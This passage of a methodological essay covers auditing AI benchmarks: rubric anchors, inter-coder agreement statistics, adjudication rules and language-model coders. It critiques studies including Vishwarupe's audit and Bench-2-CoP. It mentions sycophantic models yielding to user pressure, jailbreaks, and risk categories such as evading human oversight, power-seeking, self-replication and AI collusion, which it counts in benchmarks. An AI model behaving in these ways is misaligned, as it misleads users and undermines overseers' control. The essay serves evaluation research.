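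The wording of a question seems to affect agreement between coders more than the number of options does. In the Bean review, two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. On two questions with two options each, they agreed 95% of the time on whether a metric needs access to the model's internals or only to its responses, but only 54% of the time on whether a paper explicitly defines what it measures. Answering by coin toss would produce 50% agreement. Bean and colleagues also report 95% agreement on whether a benchmark is publicly available, a question with more than two options.

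A good compromise is to ask whether the property appears in the tasks and whether it can change the score. These two yes-or-no questions give three possible codes, so no one has to decide what "partial" means.

A scale of five or ten levels would probably add little. Coders would have to judge how much of a property a benchmark scores, and papers rarely contain enough detail for that. Longer scales also encourage people to treat codes as quantities. Yu and colleagues criticise safety benchmarks that grade harm from 1 to 5 without establishing whether each step is an equal increase in harm. Adding up a rubric's codes creates the same problem, since nothing shows that a 2 represents twice as much as a 1.

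### Rubrics without a list of properties

Bean and colleagues used a codebook that describes how each benchmark works and doesn't check it against a list of desirable properties. They derived the questions from earlier research on validity, and organised most of them under four headings:

- phenomenon: whether the paper defines what it measures, whether people dispute the definition, and whether the benchmark measures its parts separately
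- task: where the questions come from, how the makers selected them, and how closely they resemble real use
- metric: how the benchmark scores responses, and which statistics it uses to compare models
- claims: whether the conclusions fit the definition, and whether the paper includes a human baseline or an argument for the benchmark's validity

This works for benchmarks on any topic, but it judges a benchmark's claims against the benchmark's own definition. Reviewers found the two consistent in 435 entries and inconsistent in only 18. A benchmark that defines honesty very narrowly can easily pass this check, and the check can't show that the whole field ignores some other part of honesty. The codebook is more useful to a coverage audit as preparation, because a coder who has written down a benchmark's construct, task, metric and claims will find it easier to justify a code on any dimension.

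Yu and colleagues borrowed a grid from risk management, often called the Rumsfeld matrix. It sorts benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it:

- Known knowns are risks that people have documented and already monitor, such as toxic replies to a fixed set of prompts.
- Known unknowns are risks that people expect but don't fully understand, such as new kinds of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards).
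- Unknown knowns are documented problems that safety testing overlooks. Machine-learning researchers have long known, for example, that models do worse on data unlike their training data.
- Unknown unknowns are risks that nobody foresaw, such as harmful behaviour that emerges when many AI agents interact.

The grid can show that a field rarely searches for unexpected failures, which a list of specific properties would probably miss. It doesn't help much to tell most benchmarks apart, since 170 of the 210 fell into the first category. It is also hard to apply consistently. To call a risk unforeseen, a coder needs to know what researchers expected when they built the benchmark, and the risk stops being unforeseen once they publish it. Two careful coders working a few years apart could put the same benchmark in different categories.

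### How to tell whether an anchor is usable

A usable anchor refers to the benchmark's scoring rule. A coder should be able to complete the sentence "a response would lose points if…" for any benchmark that gets the top code. The words "substantive" and "incidental" don't help a coder do this. A clearer top anchor for retention would be "some marks depend on information that appears only in an earlier turn".

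It also comes with a near miss, an example that almost earns the code. In a separate experiment, Vishwarupe and colleagues had coders apply some of the same dimensions to models' responses. One response announced a three-step plan and immediately carried it out. One coder gave it a 2 for process steerability and the other a 1. They settled on a 1 because the model hadn't paused to let the user approve the plan. Printing that example next to the anchor would settle many similar cases in advance.

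Finally, coders should be able to apply the anchor without guessing what the benchmark's makers intended. Berndt and colleagues found enough information to analyse eight of their nine coding benchmarks, but only two of the eight had an explicitly stated construct, so one of the researchers had to infer it for the other six. For SWE-bench Pro, the label "software development capability" came from a sentence about the complexity of real-world software development. They marked these labels as inferred, which is good practice, but another researcher might have chosen different ones. All eight benchmarks had a reported metric, so an anchor about scoring would have required much less guesswork.

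Anchors for verification support that pass these tests might read:

- 0: The tasks do not ask the model for sources, a level of confidence, or anything else meant to help the user check or understand an answer.
- 1: Some tasks ask for such help, but neither the scoring program nor the judge's instructions mention it.
- 2: The scoring program or the judge's instructions give or remove points for such help.
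- Near miss: TruthfulQA accepts "I don't know" as a true answer. This gets a 0, because a model that declines to answer has given the user nothing to check.

Chain-of-thought would get a 0 if its only purpose is to improve the model's answer, and the rubric should include this case as a second near miss. MT-Bench would get at least a 1 because of the follow-up that asks for a simpler explanation. Whether it deserves a 2 depends on the exact instructions GPT-4 receives as a judge, which a coder can look up.

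## Coding with two people and measuring their agreement

A rubric is only useful if different people applying it assign the same codes. The usual test is to have two people code the same benchmarks separately and compare the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues did this for all 16 of their benchmarks and printed enough detail for a reader to work out what each coder decided. The reader can then check the agreement statistics and see how much the method of settling disagreements affected the findings.

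### Recruiting, training and piloting

The coders should be people who didn't write the rubric. Two people who wrote it together might agree on what counts as "incidental" because they have spent months discussing it, while someone who has only the printed anchors may read the word differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues recruited and trained two outside coders, and didn't look at the coders' work until they had to settle the disagreements.

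It also helps if the coders don't know what the auditors expect to find. Three of the same researchers, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. They had three outside annotators judge how models respond when a user pushes back, and did not show them the paper's theory or claims.

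For each dimension, coders should train on at least one benchmark that clearly earns the top code. Neither coder gave any of the 16 benchmarks a 2 for verification support, so the audit provides no evidence that they would have recognised a benchmark that deserved one. Practising on a benchmark that awards points for accurate citations would have shown whether they could.

A pilot works best when the auditors decide beforehand how much agreement is enough. In the sycophancy study, the hardest judgement was whether a model had changed its position because of a new argument or merely because of pressure. In the pilot, the annotators' agreement on this was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa (explained below), where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had set a minimum of 0.7, so they tightened the rubric, and agreement rose to 0.74.

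One of their changes was to tell annotators to record that the model had given in whenever the reason was ambiguous. This default can raise agreement without making annotators any better at telling the two cases apart. It also raises the figure for how often models gave in, so that figure looks more like an upper bound than the lower bound Vishwarupe and colleagues describe.

After the pilot, the auditors should lock the anchors. If they have to change one later, the coders should recode every benchmark on that dimension, preferably before anyone has discussed individual cases. In a separate experiment in the audit paper, the coders scored 180 model responses, met to discuss the borderline ones, and then scored the same 180 again. The agreement statistics come from the second round, so some of that agreement probably reflects what the coders remembered from the meeting. A fresh set of responses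 would have been a fairer test of the new anchors.

### Coding separately and recording evidence

The coders then work alone until both have finished. Each decision, called a cell here, gives one benchmark one code on one dimension. The main audit has 88 cells (11 benchmarks on eight dimensions), and the five added benchmarks bring the total to 128.

Coders in the Vishwarupe audit had to copy a supporting quotation and its page number for every code above zero. This is a good rule because it forces coders to find the property in the paper and lets other people check the passage. But the published record is incomplete. Of the 30 non-zero codes in the main audit, seven have a description instead of a quotation, and only one quotation has a page number. The five added benchmarks have no published quotations.

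The protocol understandably required no evidence for a zero, since a coder can't quote a passage that doesn't exist, but absence was the audit's main finding. The published record doesn't show whether a coder who entered a zero had read the scoring rule closely and found nothing, or had skimmed the paper and missed the relevant passage.

A search log would fix this. For each zero, the coder would write down:

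- which documents and files they read, and which version
- where they found the scoring rule or the judge's instructions
- which words they searched for (for verification support, these might include "explain", "source", "cite", "confidence", "uncertain" and "verify")
- the passage that came closest to earning credit, and why it fell short

MT-Bench shows why the last item matters. Both coders gave it a zero for verification support, but a search for "explain" would have found the follow-up that asks for a simpler explanation. They might still have given it a zero, but they would have had to state a reason that readers could dispute.

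The log adds only a search and a line or two of writing for each zero, because a coder has to read each benchmark's scoring rule just once for all eight dimensions. If that is too much work for the 93 zeros in the full audit, the coders could start with the zeros that the conclusions depend on most, such as the 16 for verification support.

### Calculating Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cells in which both coders gave the same code. In the main audit this was 81 of 88, or 92%. But two coders who each gave mostly zeros would often agree even if neither had read the papers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

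κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is how often the coders would match if each kept their own mix of codes but assigned them to cells at random. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as this random assignment would produce.

Vishwarupe and colleagues printed their final codes and a log of the seven disagreements, which is enough to reconstruct each coder's codes. The rows of this table show coder A's codes and the columns show coder B's.

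| | B gave 0 | B gave 1 | B gave 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gave 0** | 55 | 1 | 0 | 56 |
| **A gave 1** | 3 | 16 | 0 | 19 |
| **A gave 2** | 0 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| **Total** | 58 | 20 | 10 | 88 |

Coder A gave a zero in 56 of 88 cells and coder B in 58. If each assigned scores at random at their own rates, both would give a cell a zero 41.9% of the time (56/88 × 58/88), a 1 4.9% of the time, and a 2 1.7% of the time, for an expected agreement of 48.5%. The observed agreement was 92.05%, so kappa is (0.9205 − 0.4853) / (1 − 0.4853), or 0.85, which matches the published figure.

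The same calculation gives slightly lower values than the published ones for the rest of the audit:

| Cells | Same code | Expected agreement | Kappa, recalculated | Kappa, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main audit (11 benchmarks) | 81 of 88 | 0.485 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Five added benchmarks | 39 of 40 | 0.763 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| All 16 benchmarks | 120 of 128 | 0.557 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Main audit without the two pilot benchmarks | 66 of 72 | 0.472 | 0.84 | not given |

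The printed codes for the five added benchmarks give a kappa of 0.89, not 0.93, because coder A must have given 34 zeros and six 1s, and coder B 35 zeros and five 1s. The published 0.87 for all 16 benchmarks happens to equal the average of 0.85 and 0.93, weighted by the number of cells. If that is how Vishwarupe and colleagues got it, they should have recalculated kappa from the combined codes, because expected agreement is very different in the two sets of benchmarks. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion, but they are a good reason to publish the codes, since nobody could have found them otherwise.

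The last row concerns the two pilot benchmarks, TruthfulQA and CURATe, which helped shape the rubric. The published kappa includes their codes, though readers would normally want to know how well the coders agreed on benchmarks that did not shape the rubric. Leaving the pilot benchmarks out lowers kappa only from 0.85 to 0.84, but the difference could be large with a larger pilot.

A single kappa for the whole table also slightly overstates the coders' agreement. They gave only zeros on verification support and many higher codes on retention, so some of their agreement reflects only that benchmarks score certain properties more often than others. Calculating the expected agreement separately for each dimension and then averaging raises it from 0.49 to 0.58, which lowers kappa to 0.81.

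Auditors should also report how much of the agreement comes from shared zeros. Both coders gave a zero in 55 cells. In the 33 cells where at least one of them found something, they gave the same code 26 times, or 79%. That is still fairly good agreement, and it is more informative than the overall 92% about whether the coders could tell partial coverage from full coverage.

### What happens when nearly every code is zero

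Kappa can't be calculated for verification support in the main audit. Both coders gave all 11 benchmarks a zero, so observed and expected agreement are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Vishwarupe and colleagues mark kappa as undefined and point out that the complete agreement is the finding that matters.

Adding the five benchmarks makes kappa for verification support defined, because coder A gave one of them, HELM, a 1 and coder B gave it a 0. Across all 16 benchmarks, kappa is exactly 0. The coders agreed on 15 of the 16 (94%), but coder B used only zeros, so random assignment would also match 94% of the time. The coders had almost no opportunity to show that they could tell a benchmark that scores verification support from one that doesn't, so a kappa of 0 here doesn't mean that they were guessing.

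Process steerability has the opposite problem. Its kappa is 1.00 because both coders gave τ-bench a 1 and every other benchmark a 0. If coder B alone had given τ-bench a 0, kappa would have dropped to 0, so the 1.00 is weak evidence that the coding is reliable.

The lowest defined kappa in the main audit is 0.58, for specification handling (D1), which is whether a benchmark tests how the model deals with unclear requests. The coders agreed on eight of 11 benchmarks. On the other three, Coder A gave the higher code, scoring WildBench 1 instead of 0, and τ-bench and Common Ground 2 instead of 1. The codes on this dimension are fairly evenly spread, so the expected agreement is only 36%. The low kappa therefore comes from the three disagreements rather than from a lopsided mix of codes.

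Vishwarupe and colleagues take the low figure as support for their view that specification is a contested concept in AI evaluation. A simpler explanation is that the anchor is hard to apply. It requires a coder to decide whether clarifying a request is "incidental" or "a core measured capability", and in both τ-bench and Common Ground the model has to exchange information with someone to complete the task. Coders could easily disagree about that even if the field agreed on what specification means. Three disagreements are also very weak evidence, since kappa would have been 0.72 if the coders had agreed on WildBench.

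### Other measures of agreement

Statisticians have proposed several alternatives to Cohen's kappa. Most of them keep its basic formula and change how they calculate the agreement expected by chance.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights on a three-point scale, a disagreement between 0 and 1 counts half as much as one between 0 and 2. All seven disagreements in the main audit were one step apart, so weighted kappa is 0.88, higher than the unweighted value. Using linear weights assumes that the step from 0 to 1 matters as much as the step from 1 to 2. In a coverage audit it often doesn't, since only a 2 means that a benchmark measures the property.

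The Brennan-Prediger coefficient assumes that someone coding at random would use each option equally often. With three options, the expected agreement is one third, whatever the coders did. An observed agreement of 0.92 then gives a coefficient of (0.92 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.88. The coefficient doesn't fall sharply when nearly all the codes are the same. But auditors can raise it by adding options that nobody uses. With a fourth, unused code, the same audit would get 0.89.

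Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement from the share of the two coders' pooled codes that falls into each category. It multiplies each share by one minus that share, adds the products, and divides the sum by the number of categories minus one. In the main audit, this gives an expected agreement of 0.26 and an AC1 of 0.89. When almost every code is a zero, chance agreement is close to 0 under AC1 but close to 1 under Cohen's kappa.

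Krippendorff's alpha also combines the two coders' codes and includes a small correction for sample size. Its value here is 0.85, almost the same as kappa. Its main advantage is that it works with more than two coders and with missing codes, which is useful if a team divides up a large set of benchmarks.

| Measure | Main audit, 88 cells | Verification support, 16 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of identical codes | 0.92 | 0.94 |
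| Cohen's kappa | 0.85 | 0 |
| Weighted kappa (linear) | 0.88 | 0 |
| Brennan-Prediger | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (unordered codes) | 0.85 | 0 |

The choice of agreement measure makes little difference for the audit as a whole, but for verification support the same 15 matching codes give values from 0 to 0.94, depending on the measure. An auditor who chose the measure after seeing the codes could report whichever value suited the argument, so the choice belongs in the plan written before coding. Publishing the table of both coders' codes is better still, because readers can then calculate any measure themselves.

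### How much certainty 88 cells can give

A kappa from a small audit is only an estimate. The 88 cells in the main audit aren't independent, because a coder who misunderstands one benchmark may get several of its dimensions wrong. WildBench alone accounts for three of the seven disagreements, and without it kappa would be 0.90. Recalculating kappa with each benchmark left out in turn gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.98. Treating the cells as independent would give a narrower interval, from about 0.74 to 0.95.

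Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it doesn't account for variation among coders. A different pair, or the same pair with a different trainer, might agree less often. Having the same two people code more cells wouldn't solve this, because two people can't provide much information about how coders in general would use the rubric.

Researchers often describe kappa values using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe their 0.85 as "substantial" in the main text and "near-perfect" in an appendix, and the confidence intervals above include values in both ranges. The labels also don't reflect how the codes will be used. A kappa of 0.85 might be high enough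 for describing broad patterns across 16 benchmarks but too low for deciding whether one benchmark can support a company's safety claim.

The direction of the disagreements is more informative than any label. Including HELM, the coders disagreed eight times, and coder A gave the higher code in seven of those cases. This suggests that coder A had a lower threshold for giving credit, which is easier to fix than random mistakes. The auditors could have shown the coders a few near misses for each anchor and asked them to agree on the threshold. Kappa doesn't reveal this pattern, so it helps to count how often each coder gave the higher code.

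### When both coders agree on the wrong code

High agreement shows that two people applied the rubric in the same way, but they may both have applied it incorrectly. The best example in the audit is workflow realism (D8), where the coders agreed on all 16 benchmarks.

The anchor for a score of 1 on this dimension requires a task workflow or the use of tools. Both coders gave a 1 to Arena-Hard, which has neither. A model answers a single prompt, and a judge compares the answer with a baseline. The printed justification is that the prompts came from real users of Chatbot Arena. That makes the prompts realistic, but the anchor does not depend on where prompts come from, so Arena-Hard should get a 0 under the printed wording.

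The same thing seems to have happened with several other benchmarks. The evidence for Chatbot Arena, WildBench and Rifts is also that their material comes from real users or real conversations, and the evidence for CURATe is that its scenarios are realistic. Among the added benchmarks, MMLU-Pro has a 1 for workflow realism, although it is a set of difficult test questions with no obvious workflow, and no quotation explains the score.

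Both coders probably read "realism" in the dimension's name and gave credit for realistic content. They may have learned this in training, or each may have made the same natural mistake. Either way, they agreed perfectly on this dimension in the main audit (kappa = 1.00).

The mistake works against the auditors' own argument because it makes the gap in coverage look smaller. According to the published codes, 11 of the 16 benchmarks have at least some workflow realism. If Arena-Hard, Chatbot Arena, WildBench, Rifts and CURATe are changed to zero, the number falls to six, and the codes for the four added benchmarks among those six are also doubtful. There is no sign that the coders were trying to help the auditors, but the error is large enough to change what a reader would conclude about workflow realism.

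A second pair of coders with the same training might well repeat a shared misreading. A better check is to have someone who took no part in the coding judge whether each quotation in a sample shows what its anchor requires. This person doesn't need to read the benchmark papers. For Arena-Hard, the quoted evidence is enough to see that the anchor's requirement isn't met. The check should cover codes on which the coders agreed, since the disagreements will get attention anyway.

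### Turning two codes into one

The audit needs a single final code for each cell, so the auditors have to reconcile the differences. These are all eight disagreements, with the grounds that Vishwarupe and colleagues gave for each decision:

| Benchmark | Dimension | A | B | Final | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Repair burden | 0 | 1 | 0 | Revised anchor: the follow-ups elaborate and don't correct |
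| CURATe | Grounding | 1 | 0 | 1 | Revised anchor: later turns reuse earlier information |
| WildBench | Specification handling | 1 | 0 | 0 | Preference for the lower code |
| WildBench | Multi-turn retention | 2 | 1 | 1 | Preference for the lower code, and a senior adjudicator |
| WildBench | Grounding | 1 | 0 | 0 | Preference for the lower code, and consistency with retention |
| τ-bench | Specification handling | 2 | 1 | 1 | Preference for the lower code |
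| Common Ground | Specification handling | 2 | 1 | 1 | Senior adjudicator, to keep dimensions separate |
| HELM | Verification support | 1 | 0 | 0 | Preference for the lower code |

Discussion is the best way to start resolving a disagreement, because one coder has often noticed something the other missed. In the separate experiment on model responses, a model began its answer to a medical question by warning that drug interactions depend on kidney function, which it couldn't check. One coder gave this a 1 for verification support and the other gave it a 2. After talking it over, they chose the 2, because the user could learn from the warning exactly what to follow up. If they had followed a rule of always taking the lower code, they would have recorded a 1 and lost that reasoning.

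When coders settle disagreements by discussion, the more confident person may win regardless of the evidence, and another team can't repeat the conversation. The coders can limit both problems by writing down the passage and the part of the anchor that settled each case. For example, a reader can check the reason "The follow-ups elaborate and don't correct" against MT-Bench's questions.

Senior adjudication, in which a more experienced person decides the case, is useful when discussion gets stuck, but it relies heavily on one person's judgement. Vishwarupe and colleagues used it for Common Ground and for WildBench's retention code, and they don't identify the adjudicator. If it was one of the authors, someone with a stake in the result decided two of the cases the team considered most important. Ideally, an adjudicator should be independent of the authors, see both coders' evidence without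 knowing who gave which code, and base the decision only on the anchor. The Common Ground decision fails the last condition, because it was made partly to avoid giving high codes on three related dimensions.

The third method is to take the lower code automatically. It is quick, anyone can repeat it, and it doesn't require unblinding the coders or holding another meeting. Vishwarupe and colleagues used this rule for the experiment on model responses and favoured it in the audit. They argue that it makes the audit "conservative rather than generous".

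Whether taking the lower code is cautious depends on the claim. It would be cautious if auditors wanted to show that benchmarks cover a property well, because it would make their case harder to prove. But Vishwarupe and colleagues wanted to show that coverage is missing, and the lower code makes that easier because each doubtful cell counts towards the gap. The cautious rule for a claim of absence is to take the higher code and check whether the gap remains.

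Six of the seven disagreements in the main audit ended with the lower code, as did the one over HELM. The exception was CURATe, where the revised anchor clearly required a 1. The higher code also had a reasonable basis in the anchors in at least one other case, WildBench. Some of its tasks include a chat history of several turns, and when the last message refers back to something earlier, the model must use information from previous turns to answer it. The revised grounding anchor requires this for a 1. The final code is still 0, partly for consistency with the retention code, but letting one dimension decide another undermines the point of coding them separately.

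Since there are so few disagreements, it is easy to work out the results under each rule:

| Result for all 16 benchmarks | Always the lower code | As published | Always the higher code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells above zero, of 128 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| Cells with a 2, of 128 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Benchmarks with a zero for verification support | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Benchmarks with a 2 for specification handling | 1 | 1 | 3 |

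The overall results hardly change. Even under the most generous rule, only 10% of cells get a 2, and process steerability still has only one non-zero code. Verification support would also still be largely missing.

Two narrower claims are less robust. The first is that each interactional benchmark covers a different part of alignment. With the higher codes, Rifts, τ-bench and Common Ground would all have a 2 for specification handling, and Common Ground would have a 2 on every dimension where Rifts has a 2. Their coverage would still differ, but it would overlap more than it does with the published codes.

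The other result, that all 16 benchmarks score zero for verification support, depends on how HELM is coded. Coder A gave HELM a 1 because its explanation metrics make reasoning more transparent. Coder B gave it a zero because the metrics are diagnostics for researchers and don't help users. If coder A's score had been adopted, the result would have been 15 of 16.

Coder B's argument is good if the metrics are only for researchers, since the rubric excludes anything that serves the scoring process. But Vishwarupe and colleagues also justify the zero by saying that user-facing verification has to be "the scored property", which is the requirement for a 2. A benchmark can get a 1 for including explanations that it doesn't evaluate. Without a quotation from HELM's documentation, a reader can't tell whether the explanations were part of the models' answers. The disagreement appears only in an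 appendix, while the abstract describes verification support as absent from every benchmark. It would be more accurate to say that no benchmark measures verification support, and that the coders disagreed about whether one partly includes it.

### How larger reviews checked their coding

Having two people code everything is practical for 16 benchmarks but takes a lot of work for hundreds. Bean and colleagues assigned each of their 445 articles to one main reviewer. A second person then translated that reviewer's answers into a shorter list of options, and the main reviewer checked the translation. This catches clerical mistakes, but it doesn't show whether two people would read an article the same way, because the second person worked from the first one's answers.

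To measure agreement between reviewers, the team had a random sample of 46 articles, about a tenth of the total, reviewed twice. The average Brennan-Prediger coefficient over 30 questions was 0.524, which is equivalent to 76% agreement on a question with two options and 68% on one with three.

The equivalent figure for the Vishwarupe audit is 0.88, but its coding wasn't necessarily that much better. The Bean review had 29 reviewers, and its codebook included difficult questions, such as whether people dispute the definition of a concept. The Vishwarupe audit had two coders who trained together, and many of its cells were easy. For example, it takes little judgement to see that TruthfulQA, which consists of single questions, doesn't test memory over several turns. The two figures were also calculated differently, since one is an average over separate questions and the other treats all the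 cells as a single set.

Average agreement can look acceptable even when the reviewers barely agreed on some questions. They gave the same answer only 54% of the time on whether a paper explicitly defines what it measures. For a question with two options, that is a Brennan-Prediger coefficient of 0.08. Cohen's kappa could be even lower. The review reports that 78.2% of articles provide a definition. If both reviewers had said yes to about that share of the sample, they would agree 66% of the time by chance, so 54% agreement would give a negative kappa. The 78.2% is therefore one of the review's less reliable figures, even though it comes from 445 articles. Auditors who double-code only a sample should publish the agreement for each question next to the result it affects.

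After their pilot, Yu and colleagues divided up the full set of benchmarks. One author coded each benchmark, another checked the codes, and they discussed any differences. They give no agreement coefficient in describing the process, and this method couldn't have produced a meaningful one, because someone who sees a colleague's code before forming an opinion will tend to accept it unless it is clearly wrong.

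Cross-checking probably removes many plain errors, such as a misread table, and it covers all 210 benchmarks, whereas the Bean team's double review covered a tenth of the articles. But it doesn't measure how much the results depend on who did the coding. This matters more in the Yu review because the coders had also developed the coding scheme together. A large team could have a second author check everything and an outside coder independently recode a random sample of 30 or 40 benchmarks. If some codes are rare, the team should add extra benchmarks that received them to the sample and report the agreement on those separately.

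### What to publish

A spreadsheet with one row for each cell is the most useful thing auditors can release. It should contain both coders' original codes, the quotation or search log behind each, the final code and the reason for any change. Auditors should calculate agreement from the original codes, which the coders assigned before any discussion. Vishwarupe and colleagues did this in the sycophancy study, and they published the pilot figures as well as the later, higher ones.

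The Vishwarupe audit provides most of what readers need to check its coding. They can reconstruct both coders' work from the final codes and disagreement log. But the audit lacks evidence for the zeros, quotations for the added benchmarks, and the passages behind codes that were rejected when the coders disagreed. Someone who wanted to reopen the HELM decision would most need the missing evidence from coder A.

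## Using language models as coders

Two people can code a few dozen benchmarks by hand, but not hundreds of thousands of questions. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 194,955 questions, because at a minute each the work would take one person about 3,250 hours, or nearly two working years. Auditors also use language models for a first screening, as Bean and colleagues did to cut 2,189 articles to a number people could read.

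Auditors rarely need a language model to code whole benchmarks. It is more useful when they code single questions, as they might for MMLU, which has questions on 57 subjects.

### Setting up the coding

A careful procedure has five steps:

1. People code a reference sample by hand. It needs enough questions from every benchmark and enough examples of every property, so auditors usually have to add examples of rare properties to a random sample. At least two people should code each question, because nobody should expect a model to agree with people more often than they agree with each other.
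2. The auditors use one part of the sample to choose a model and write the prompt. They set the rest aside, since a prompt that they have adjusted to fit certain questions will look better on those questions than on new ones.
3. They test the model on the rest of the sample, separately for each property and each benchmark. Recall is the share of questions with a property that the model finds, and precision is the share of the model's labels that are right.
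4. The model codes everything, and the auditors record its exact version and keep every raw reply. If the model has to quote the words that justify each label, people can check the labels later.
5. The auditors correct the totals for the model's error rates and read the smallest categories themselves.

The full run can go wrong without anyone noticing. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) collected about 350,000 ratings from language models, running each request three times to see how consistent the models were. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies, because the service that passed on the requests was returning stored replies. Some models also returned empty replies because the limit on reply length was too low. In a coverage audit, a program might record an empty reply as "no properties found", and the auditors would then report a gap that doesn't exist.

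### How Bench-2-CoP worked

Prandi and colleagues asked whether the benchmarks that AI companies cite cover the risks in the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code lists features that could make a model dangerous, including capabilities (what the model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do).

They searched public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for commonly used benchmarks and chose five. They added Humanity's Last Exam, which none of those documents cited, to see whether a newer benchmark would do better.

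| Benchmark | Content | Questions | In the reference sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional exam questions | 115,700 | 317 |
| BBQ | Questions that test for social stereotypes | 58,492 | 160 |
| CommonsenseQA | Questions that require everyday knowledge | 10,962 | 30 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Tasks that earlier models found difficult | 6,511 | 30 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions written by experts | 2,500 | 30 |
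| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 790 | 30 |

Five researchers coded the reference sample of 597 questions. They first coded 20 questions together to agree on what the definitions meant. At least one person then coded each question, and two or more coded about 120 of them. Prandi and colleagues measured how well the coders agreed on these 120 but don't report the result, so readers can't tell how difficult the task was.

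They then compared three language models' codes with the human codes. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.69 and 0.77, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 and 0.74. They used the same 597 questions to choose the best model and to report its performance, so the reported agreement is probably slightly too high. Gemini then coded the whole corpus. For each question, it received the text, the answer options, the correct answer and any accompanying notes, and it returned a list of codes without explanations.

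Prandi and colleagues' Bench-2-CoP lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities, while the safety chapter of the final Code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists 14 and ten. Bench-2-CoP omits the capacity to cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights, and it combines misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values into one propensity. Its list may come from an earlier draft, because the paper appeared in August 2025, soon after the final version, which Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online copy, dates to 10 July 2025.

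The mismatch doesn't affect the study's main findings, but a company couldn't use the study to check whether its own tests cover threats to fundamental rights. The Code also lists these items as potential sources of risk for companies to consider, and doesn't require a benchmark for each one.

### What Bench-2-CoP found

The paper gives a total for each property and, separately, a count for each benchmark. The table shows both, because they don't always match.

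| Property | Type | Total as published | Sum of the six benchmarks | Largest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | Propensity | 104,640 | 106,680 | MMLU, 88,648 |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 | 55,831 | BBQ, 54,202 |
| Lack of performance reliability | Propensity | 36,258 | 36,058 | MMLU, 27,816 |
| Processing several modalities, such as text and images | Capability | 9,502 | 10,002 | MMLU, 6,649 |
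| Tendency to deploy capabilities harmfully | Propensity | 1,857 | 1,852 | Humanity's Last Exam, 1,852 |
| Lawlessness | Propensity | 1,353 | 1,395 | MMLU, 1,073 |
| Long-horizon planning | Capability | 851 | 851 | BIG-Bench Hard, 574 |
| Misalignment | Propensity | 813 | 824 | MMLU, 808 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | Capability | 642 | 642 | BIG-Bench Hard, 300 |
| Control of physical systems | Capability | 277 | 277 | BBQ, 245 |
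| Tool use | Capability | 191 | 191 | Humanity's Last Exam, 179 |
| Learning new tasks | Capability | 169 | 169 | Humanity's Last Exam, 135 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Capability | 31 | 31 | MMLU, 29 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | Capability | 17 | 17 | MMLU, 16 |
| Power-seeking or resisting changes to its goals | Propensity | 15 | 15 | Humanity's Last Exam, 15 |
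| Self-reasoning | Capability | 11 | 11 | TruthfulQA, 11 |
| Autonomy | Capability | 5 | 5 | MMLU, 4 |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 | 0 | |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Capability | 0 | 0 | |
| Automating AI research | Capability | 0 | 0 | |
| Colluding with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 | 0 | |
| Poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 | 0 | |

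Prandi and colleagues also report averages that give each benchmark equal weight, so that MMLU doesn't dominate. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions concern hallucination and 31.2% concern reliability. One question can have several labels, so the averages for all properties add up to more than 100%.

The totals differ for six of the nine propensities, but the largest of these gaps, for lawlessness, is only about 3%. The published total for multiple modalities looks like an addition error, because the six counts add up to exactly 500 more. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but they are a good reason to publish the raw codes.

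The main conclusion is that these benchmarks contain many questions about factual accuracy and bias, and almost none about the capabilities that worry people most, such as escaping human control. This is very likely true of these six benchmarks, since most of them test general knowledge and reasoning, and there is little reason to expect such tests to check whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

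The corpus is less representative of what AI companies test. Prandi and colleagues' own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic both cited SecureBio's tests of biological risks and SWE-bench, in which models fix faults in real software. Neither is in the corpus. Including SecureBio would almost certainly have raised the count of 17 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised evaluations from outside organisations, but say these are often confidential and not part of a standard public process. That is a fair reason to omit confidential tests, but it doesn't explain why they omitted tests they had found in public documents.

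The size of the corpus is also misleading. MMLU's test set has only about 14,000 questions, so the figure of 115,700 seems to include MMLU's practice and training questions. Those questions never affect a model's MMLU score, and they would make up about half of the corpus.

### What the labels mean

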